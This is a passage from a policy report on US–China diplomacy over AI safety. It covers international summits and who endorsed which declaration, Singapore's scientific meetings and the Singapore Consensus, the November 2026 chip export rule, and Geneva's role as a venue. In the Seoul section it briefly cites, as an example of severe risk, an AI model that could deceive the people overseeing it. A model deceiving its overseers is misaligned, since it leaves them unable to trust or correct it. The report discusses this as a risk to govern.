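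Bessent did little to weaken the suspicion when he announced the Shenzhen agreement. In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous", said that the United States must stay ahead, and said he expected the chip restrictions to remain. He had taken a similar position ten days earlier, when he told the dinner audience in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and would keep competing while they worked together to contain AI risks, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American interest in AI safety was real and that the restrictions would stay regardless.

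Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the "friendliest, most positive" of the presidents' meetings in 2026, but told Bloomberg that it would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

### The G20 in Miami

The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December 2026. The venue is Trump's own golf resort near Miami, which is far from neutral ground. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come and that they would meet there, according to aif.ru's Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). He told other reporters only that China would be represented in some form, according to the Romanian article *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

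The main themes of the G20 summit in Miami are cutting regulation, energy security and new technologies. AI would fit under new technologies, but there is no sign of a specific plan for it. The United States had already cut back the G20 agenda by July, and sources described the summit as a "backdrop" for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. The shorter agenda could leave the presidents more time for AI, which they could use to put the Shenzhen agreement in writing or to name the offices at each end of the incident channel. But the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January, so they may well spend the time on tariffs and chips instead.

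## AI summits hosted by other countries

Since 2023, American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI at international summits, alongside officials from dozens of other countries. One series began at Bletchley Park in England and deals mainly with civilian AI. Another, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague. The summits usually end with a declaration that governments can choose to endorse, so there is a public record of which hosts' declarations the United States and China have endorsed.

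The host of an AI summit is also its convener, because it invites the guests, sets the agenda and leads the drafting, which is much more than Switzerland did in 2024. Six of the seven summits held so far were in countries with a defence treaty with the United States. A Chinese policy of refusing texts drafted by American allies would therefore have ruled out nearly all of the summits' texts. India, the only other host, has a disputed border with China and works with the United States on security, so it is not neutral either.

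### Who endorsed what

| Summit | Host | Attendance | US endorsed? | China endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | US under secretary of state; Chinese ambassador | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | US vice president; Chinese vice minister | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | US in both the leaders' and ministers' sessions; China in the ministers' session | Yes | No |
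| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with four co-hosts | Senior Pentagon official; Chinese government delegation | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | US vice president; Chinese vice premier | No | Yes |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Both attended, level unclear | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Level unclear | Yes | Yes |

Official lists support most of these entries. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states endorsed the Seoul text but does not name them. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), which cites the ministry, reports that the United States endorsed it and China declined. The New Delhi entries come from news reports, including one by ThePrint (2026) that quotes an Indian government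 release. China is on the Government of the Netherlands' list of 57 countries (2023) for the Hague text, although a 2026 Reuters report says that China stayed out of it.

China endorsed three of the six texts from American allies, and the United States endorsed four. The host's alliances alone therefore do not explain either government's decisions.

### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited China to the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 despite objections in his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

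China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The US delegation included Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had tightened its chip controls on China two weeks earlier. Wu told the opening session that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI, which sounds like an indirect complaint about the chip controls.

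The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which the participating countries agreed on the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and that developers did not fully understand what these models could do. It expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

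Britain offered China a place among what its announcement called the "leading AI nations" (UK government, 2023), and a text that gave China little to fear. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not mention chips, and it allows countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Signatories promised to work through existing international bodies, which would include the United Nations, and to help developing countries build up their own AI. They also agreed to identify shared risks and to write their "respective" policies, so countries would not inspect each other's models.

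Britain also limited China's part in the summit, including it in the general discussion but not in the group that went on to the technical work. On the second day, Sunak held a smaller session with leaders and company executives on testing new models for safety. The United States took part, but China did not. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) took up the results of that session six months later, again without China.

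China signed the AI safety declaration at Bletchley even though Britain, the host, was openly on America's side, had set the agenda itself and kept China out of a session on testing. This is evidence that China does not need a neutral host before it will endorse such a text. However, a neutral host would have had less reason to keep China out of that session, and Chinese scientists might then have joined the work that followed.

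The United States and China also both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The summit took place less than two weeks after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and three weeks before the Dutch government announced limits on exports of chipmaking equipment that the United States had pressed for.

China could sign partly because the Hague text required so little of signatories. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, called it "modest" and reported criticism that it did not address drones that kill without human intervention or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. As a next step, the United States put forward its own framework for military AI, while China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial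 intelligence*.

### Two refusals in Seoul

RSIS argued on 21 May 2024 that American and Chinese support for the Hague and Bletchley documents showed "some common ground to work with". The AI Seoul Summit opened the same day, one week after the Geneva talks, and China endorsed neither of the summit's main declarations.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when an AI system's risks become "severe" and to develop guidelines for testing together. The Independent explained that a severe risk might be a model that could help someone acquire chemical weapons or one that could deceive the people overseeing it. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul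 summit* (2024).

China's reasons are unclear. It may have disliked joining a project that others had begun without it at Bletchley, or worried that joint work on testing would reveal too much about Chinese models. But the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed a separate set of safety commitments for companies at the same summit. Beijing presumably could have stopped it, so the government was probably not rejecting the whole subject of AI safety.

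In September, South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives considered the new "Blueprint for Action" more action-oriented than the Hague text. The blueprint was still not legally binding, but three passages may have troubled China.

REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring dangerous military AI. A Chinese official could easily read this as support for export controls, even though the same paragraph includes the caveat that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. The document also acknowledges the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States had put forward in The Hague. The declaration appears in a list with several UN processes,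 but China may not have wanted to endorse any text that gave it standing.

The Blueprint calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi affirmed human control over the decision itself. China evidently did not object to the basic principle, but the Blueprint applies it more broadly. It seems to cover an AI system that warns of incoming missiles, which the Lima statement does not.

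These are guesses about China's motives. The choice of host is a less likely explanation, because the same governments were involved when China agreed. South Korea had co-hosted the summit in The Hague, and the Netherlands co-hosted the one in Seoul. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, also helped run the AI Seoul Summit. China later endorsed the Paris statement, which calls the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul "essential" to cooperation on safety.

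### Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, China endorsed the final statement and the United States did not. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. The hosts' alignments alone would have suggested the opposite result, since France is a NATO ally of the United States and its co-organiser, India, was on better terms with Washington than with Beijing.

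Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill report that the United States gave no immediate reason for staying out, but Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit suggests some. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and criticised cooperation with authoritarian governments.

The statement also includes points that an American administration of this kind would dislike. It calls for a global dialogue on AI governance, as the UN General Assembly had planned, and for avoiding "market concentration" in an industry that American companies dominate. Much of it covers energy use, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries, and only a short paragraph covers trust and safety.

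Much of the Paris summit statement suited China. CGTN's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) emphasised the statement's "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach". The text encouraged open models, which several Chinese companies were releasing, and included a promise to help developing countries. It also listed the World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next milestones. China could sign without accepting any limit on its frontier models, and could appear more cooperative than the United States by doing so.

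Britain also declined to sign the Paris statement, which China accepted, so the split was not simply between the two powers and their allies. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Fifteen months earlier, Britain had persuaded both the United States and China to endorse a declaration.

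### A Coruña and New Delhi

Two summits in February 2026 are easier to compare because the same two presidents were in office and the summits were about two weeks apart.

On 5 February 2026, the United States and China declined to join the REAIM declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. That day, 35 of the 85 countries present agreed to its 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries. The principles included clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

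Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted responsible limits but feared restricting itself while its adversaries did not. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe. None of them spoke for the US or Chinese government, but Brekelmans's explanation fits both.

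Both powers then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that it came out a day later than expected. The declaration covers access to AI, economic growth, science and training as well as security. It contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

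China and the United States both signed in New Delhi but not in A Coruña, probably because the New Delhi text called for almost nothing from either government, while the A Coruña text called for specific practices in a field where they are military rivals. India was also less closely tied to the United States than Spain was, which might explain China's decisions but not those of the United States.

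### What the summits can show

The specificity of a summit's text is a better predictor of whether both powers endorsed it than the host is. The three texts that both endorsed, from The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi, were all general, and China declined the more specific ones from Seoul and A Coruña. The United States doesn't fit this pattern as well, since it endorsed the specific texts from Seoul and declined a fairly loose one from Paris. It endorsed all four texts from the 2023 and 2024 summits, when Biden was president, but has endorsed one of three under Trump.

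Seven summits are too few to separate these explanations. There is also a risk of judging a text to be strong because a country refused to sign it. Both series became more specific at their second meeting, and South Korea hosted both of those meetings. China might also have refused to sign the Hague text if it had been as detailed as the Blueprint, but this cannot be tested.

The summits did not need a neutral venue, and the hosts had their own reasons for wanting them. The summit in The Hague may have had extra value because Blinken had just called off his trip to Beijing, but there is no sign that the American and Chinese delegates used it to talk to each other.

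The hosts had much more influence over who came. Britain invited China but excluded it from one session. South Korea did not invite Russia to the REAIM summit because of the war in Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. A convener could make these choices in any city. Neutral advice did not determine the outcome either. UNIDIR advised the successive REAIM hosts (UNIDIR 2026), and the number of great powers willing to sign still fell from two to one to none.

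Little evidence suggests that endorsing a text changed what Chinese officials believed. At Bletchley, China endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm and loss of control. Six months later in Geneva, Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed such worries. A science ministry official had represented China at Bletchley and a diplomat led its team in Geneva, so the two may have disagreed. Either way, the endorsement did not commit the next delegation to taking the risk seriously. Switzerland, which plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, would be the first host in the series that is neither a US ally nor in a border dispute with China.

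## Singapore as a host

Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States and no territorial dispute with China, and rivals have met there before. In November 2015, Xi met Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president, there in the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. Beijing had turned down Ma's proposal to meet at the APEC summit it hosted a year earlier, and Xi could hardly have gone to Taipei, so they needed a third country. In June 2018, Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, on Singapore's Sentosa island.

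Singapore also hosts the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference that a London think tank has convened almost every year since 2002. In 2023, China refused an American request for its defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions, to meet the American defence secretary at the conference, although both men attended. Li's successor met the defence secretary there a year later. Attending the same conference was evidently not enough to bring about a meeting that one side did not want.

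### Ties with both governments

In 2024, Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute, a state-backed body that studies how to test AI models. That July, Singapore and the United States said in a fact sheet that scientists from their two institutes would meet in September to choose joint testing projects (EIN Presswire, *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue*, 2024). Singapore also promised to support a meeting of national AI safety institutes, which the United States later held in San Francisco without China.

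Singapore's work with China has dealt more with rules. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025) that AI safety and governance was one focus of a policy dialogue with China in 2024. By November 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a Chinese state research institute, CAICT, had finished comparing their frameworks for governing AI. The comparison could save companies operating in both countries from doing the same compliance work twice, according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. Singapore has also compared its testing framework with that of NIST, the American standards agency.

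OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have a presence in Singapore, and Anthropic planned to open an office there, according to *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Singapore's research links with Chinese laboratories are less visible, except at the scientific meetings that IMDA organises.

### The Singapore Consensus

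One of those meetings produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. IMDA organised the meeting with support from Teo's ministry, according to IMDA's *SCAI 2025*, so Singapore was both convener and host. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended on 26 April 2025. Many of them were probably already in the city for a machine-learning conference with about 8,500 participants.

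A planning committee of eight scholars prepared the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025). Two were from Tsinghua University, three from American universities, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from Singapore. Some of them also lead other dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The committee started from the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and from other research agendas. The *Consensus* names five institutions, none of them Chinese, among the sources of these agendas: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and Britain's AI safety institute.

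The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to comments made in writing and at the meeting. The published account mentions no vote. The aim was to record points of "broad consensus", which is easier than getting every participant to accept every sentence. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* calls the text a "living document" that is still open to comments.

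The American contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The list includes no major Chinese AI company and no US federal agency. Everyone contributed as an individual. The meeting was therefore Track 2 between the United States and China, although officials from Singapore, Britain, Japan and elsewhere took part.

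Song and her colleagues sorted the research into risk assessment, development and control because they wanted "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. If a company feared that its model could help someone make a pathogen, research on risk assessment would help it measure how much the model adds to what that person could already do. Research on development would give it ways to build the model without that ability and to check that they had worked. Research on control would help it notice and stop dangerous use after release. The three areas roughly follow the stages of a model's life, whichever country the model comes from.

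### How the agenda avoids containment

The Consensus covers technical research but not AI policy research, so the participants did not have to discuss who may buy advanced chips, whether anyone should pause development, or which country should slow down.

Song and colleagues highlight "areas of mutual interest" in technical research, where developers would gain from sharing results even with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing. Their examples for AI include risk evaluations, risk management standards and some verification methods. They argue that an AI accident, or a malicious user with a capable model, would harm everyone.

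This largely removes the reason to suspect containment. Sharing a better test for dangerous biological knowledge would give a Chinese laboratory another useful tool and, unlike an agreed pause, would not lock in anyone's lead. Chinese scientists can also check whether a published method works on their own models, so they don't need to trust American motives to use it.

The difficulty returns when somebody wants to use the research. The Consensus treats carefully defined risk thresholds as an area of mutual interest, but a threshold has little effect until somebody decides what must happen to a model that crosses it. A Chinese company might reasonably ask who will make that policy decision. Teo wanted the work to lead to policy eventually, and told the 2025 meeting that the participants would discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy".

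*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) comes closer to the dispute than the earlier edition. It treats the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as one of the most urgent subjects. It estimates that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and recommends that developers test them for the worst possible misuse before release. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, so a rule based on this research might affect them more than their American rivals. It also recommends research on hardware that would let companies or governments prove they were keeping their commitments. The contributors nevertheless include people from Alibaba and Huawei, though they may not have agreed with every priority.

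### The second meeting

IMDA held the second meeting at a hotel on Sentosa in May 2026. It aimed to update the research priorities and promote international cooperation on them, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 members, 2 from Chinese organisations | 14 members, 5 from Chinese organisations |
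| Writing coordinators | 5, none from Chinese organisations | 7, including 2 from Concordia AI |
| Major Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |

The fourth area, societal resilience, means preparing for failures and misuse that other safeguards do not prevent, such as by patching vulnerable software faster. It was already a small part of the 2025 text. Bengio and colleagues gave it more prominence because incidents had increased.

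They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. For each principle, the report compares rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and describes what developers do in practice. It goes a little beyond the 2025 agenda, because it covers what companies do now as well as what scientists should study.

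The clearest joint work from the meetings is the texts they produced. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo welcomed offers of funding for the research projects the Consensus had prioritised, but did not name the funders or the projects. There is no public record of American and Chinese laboratories running an experiment together as a result of the meetings.

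### No official talks in Singapore

Singapore is not known to have hosted official US–China talks on AI, or to have offered to host them. The two governments held their known working sessions in Geneva and New York.

In September 2026, Singapore's Foreign Minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also proposed to the UN that governments explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, a treaty that would set broad principles and create institutions to apply them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries try out a shared system for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as aviation reporting does. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries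 and the European Commission, which Norway and Finland hosted.

Wong's proposal overlaps with the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, which still has no public definition of an incident. If Wong's group agreed on categories of incident, American and Chinese officials could use them without going to Singapore or accepting it as a mediator.

Singapore will have an occasion to host US–China talks on AI in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The United States and China regularly send leaders or ministers to ASEAN's summits with outside powers. They could discuss AI on the sidelines, as their presidents have done at APEC.

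### The November 2026 chip rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced AI chips in third countries. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been renting time on them in data centres elsewhere. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

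One part of the rule applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, and operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Another part applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the Commerce Department says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up in China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, pointed out in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*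 (The Business Times) that two companies in the same building in Singapore could face different rules because of where their headquarters are.

Singapore was a likely target. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go to buyers elsewhere without entering the country. This is legal in itself, but makes it harder to see where chips end up.

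The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating it, in part over whether it diverted chips to China. The United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

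### Is Singapore neutral?

To be a neutral host, Singapore needs each government to accept that it is not acting for the other. After the chip rule, Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. He also said that his government would act against companies that used Singapore to get around them, and that it could help American officials check how companies there were using their chips. A Chinese delegate who sees the controls as containment might still conclude that Singapore is helping to enforce them.

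The same delegate could find other reasons for doubt. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. On 20 May 2026, the day after the second scientific exchange ended, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg described Pax Silica to Southeast Asian ministers at a meeting he hosted in Singapore, according to VietnamPlus' *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to keep the chip restrictions. GIC may have invested only for the return, and there is no sign that Chinese participants have objected.

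American officials have their own reasons to be suspicious of Singapore. Before the rule, data centres there could legally supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Singapore has also not ruled out joining WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026. Teo told Parliament in September that Singapore was considering an invitation, and that comparing individual initiatives was less useful than looking at its relations with each partner as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). The newspaper also cited an August Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell about a dozen countries that joining the Chinese framework would exclude them from Pax Silica. If the United States does this, Singapore may have to choose between the two.

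Singaporean officials say the country is open to both sides. Wong said in Beijing, five days after the chip rule, that he wanted Singapore to be "a place that's open", where companies from different countries could show and use their technology. He accepted that some separation might be unavoidable in sensitive areas. Tan Kiat How, a junior minister, told a Singapore–China forum in September that countries did not have to regulate AI in the same way, but needed enough common ground on testing, safeguards and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

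Brad Gastwirth, head of research at the hardware supplier Circular Technology, told Reuters that Singapore was becoming "a neutral hub" for American and Chinese AI companies. But Harjani (2025), writing about Singapore's AI policy, thought that navigating between the two countries was perhaps the most daunting challenge it faced. Despite the chip rule, Helberg said on 1 December that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and praised its response to the new controls, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. That praise might harm Singapore's reputation for neutrality in Beijing more than the rule did.

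Chinese opinion is harder to establish. Chinese commentators have questioned Singapore's neutrality. In 2016, Global Times accused it of trying to make a summit document include an international ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea, which Singapore's ambassador denied. More recently, Premier Li Qiang met Wong in November 2026, and Singapore's foreign ministry said they had both welcomed the comparison of AI frameworks. But Beijing dislikes losing AI companies to Singapore. After the Chinese startup Manus moved there and Meta bought it, China banned the founders from travelling, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters cited. China told another company, MiroMind, not to send its staff abroad. These measures suggest worry about losing talent more than a belief that Singapore works for Washington.

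### What the city explains

IMDA organised both scientific meetings in the same city, so the venue cannot explain why large Chinese companies came only in 2026. That year, Concordia AI joined the secretariat and the writing team, and Chinese organisations held more than a third of the committee's seats, up from a quarter. These changes may have brought in the companies. The new focus on agents may also have contributed, because IMDA wanted to learn how leading developers managed agents.

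Singapore probably made it easier for some people to attend. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, and it is hard to imagine one of its employees contributing to a joint text with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting in San Francisco. But a third country can't help people whose own government won't let them travel. China's travel ban would have stopped the founders of Manus, for example, if they had wanted to attend.

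Singapore's government convened the meetings through its agency, so they would not have happened in this form without it. But scientists from the two countries also met in Shanghai in July 2025, so they had other ways to talk.

Agreement seems to have depended more on the limited agenda than on the location, and a convener could set the same limits in Geneva. IMDA's staff coordinated some of the writing, which may have helped because Singapore is not competing with either country to build the most powerful models. The text also imposed few obligations, as it set research priorities without requiring any company or government to fund the work.

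No public evidence indicates that the meetings changed Chinese participants' beliefs about American motives. Several committee members had worked together for years, so they probably started out less suspicious than most. Neither list of contributors includes the officials who led the government talks in Geneva and New York.

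## Switzerland and the UN bodies in Geneva

The Swiss government and the United Nations both host talks in Geneva. The Swiss government gives rival countries a place to meet and leaves the discussion to them. The UN and its agencies, many of which have their headquarters or a large office in the city, hold their own meetings, where every member state has a seat and the members negotiate the agenda beforehand. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, only the Swiss government hosted them.

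China views the UN much more favorably than the Trump administration does. A meeting in Geneva can therefore be held in a neutral country but run by the UN, which only China wants in charge.

### What Switzerland lends

Swiss diplomats use the term "good offices" to describe several services. One is acting as a protecting power, which means looking after a country's interests where it has no embassy. Switzerland has done this for the United States in Iran since 1980, and its diplomats carry messages between the two governments. They also sometimes mediate in other disputes, but for the United States and China they have mostly provided a place to meet.

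In May 2025, Bessent and He Lifeng held their trade talks at the lakeside residence of the Swiss ambassador to the UN in Geneva. The Swiss supplied the villa and the police, but there is no sign that they proposed any terms. Swiss ministers met the two delegations separately and discussed American tariffs on Swiss goods with Bessent. In August, Trump still put a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, though he later lowered it.

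A month after hosting the US–China AI talks of 2024, Switzerland took on the more ambitious role of convener. On 15 and 16 June it held a summit on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort near Lucerne, without inviting Russia. China had accepted Switzerland as host of the AI talks, but it stayed away from the summit, saying that a peace conference needed the equal participation of both sides. It might have made the same objection wherever the summit met. But a government that only provides a venue doesn't choose the participants, so it avoids objections about whom it invited.

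### Sanctions and Swiss neutrality

A neutral country stays out of other countries' wars and military alliances, but it may still impose sanctions. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. The Swiss government still considered itself neutral, but both sides must accept a go-between.

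China has less reason to object to Switzerland. Switzerland recognised the People's Republic in 1950, has had a free trade agreement with it since 2014, and did not join the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule left Switzerland out of the group of close allies that could buy advanced AI chips freely. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, but a Chinese delegate would still find it hard to see Switzerland as an enforcer of chip controls.

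Switzerland does not seem to have lost any talks between the United States and China by joining the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, since both governments came to Geneva in 2024 and again in 2025. The precedent might still worry Chinese officials. If the EU imposed heavy sanctions on China, perhaps over Taiwan, Switzerland might well join those too.

### The summit planned for 2027

Switzerland will take on a larger role when it hosts the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said in July 2026 that the summit would open in Geneva on 21 June 2027, following those in France and India. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first morning of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He invited everyone in the hall, including the Chinese delegation, and said they could contribute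 to the preparations at the AI for Good summit later that week. He did not announce any themes or draft text.

As the convener, Switzerland will have to decide who attends which session and how specific the declaration should be, choices that divided the two powers at earlier summits. It will also find it harder to keep its own views out of sight. Rösti also spoke that morning for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly democratic governments that Switzerland chaired in 2026, and warned that governments could use AI for arbitrary surveillance. Beijing could easily take this as a reference to China. Trump had ordered the United States out of the coalition in January 2026, so Switzerland was not following Washington by speaking for it.

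### The ITU and AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications standards. As of July 2026, its head was Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, whose predecessor was Chinese. The ITU has held the AI for Good summit since 2017, mostly to promote uses of AI in health, education and development.

On 2 July 2026, Bogdan-Martin helped launch a commission to expand access to AI, made up of about 44 political leaders, UN officials and executives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies represented. The Chinese company ZTE also has a member. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

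Chinese organisations were much more active in the technical sessions than on the main stage. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models that companies use to build many other products. China's CAICT, which compared AI frameworks with Singapore, is leading the effort to turn the standard into a working test system. Chinese experts also lead a new group on AI in robots and other machines. The group will next meet in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American company Broadcom who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was, while the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves."

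ITU standards are voluntary, but they can influence what buyers and regulators ask for. Stokel-Walker notes that whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe. An American company might therefore distrust a safety test designed by CAICT, just as a Chinese company might distrust one from Washington. China's influence in these groups seems to come mainly from attending them, and American companies could do the same.

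### UNIDIR's conference

UNIDIR, which advised the REAIM hosts, studies military technology but does not negotiate. Its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics met in Geneva in 2026. In an interview on the sidelines for Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman told Ryan Hass that the United States and China shared a "mutual anxiety" about what AI could do to national security.

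Both men belong to the Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua, and the conference gave them an ordinary reason to be in Geneva. The UN plays only a small part in any private conversations there, and a large trade fair might be nearly as good a setting for them.

### The vote on the Scientific Panel

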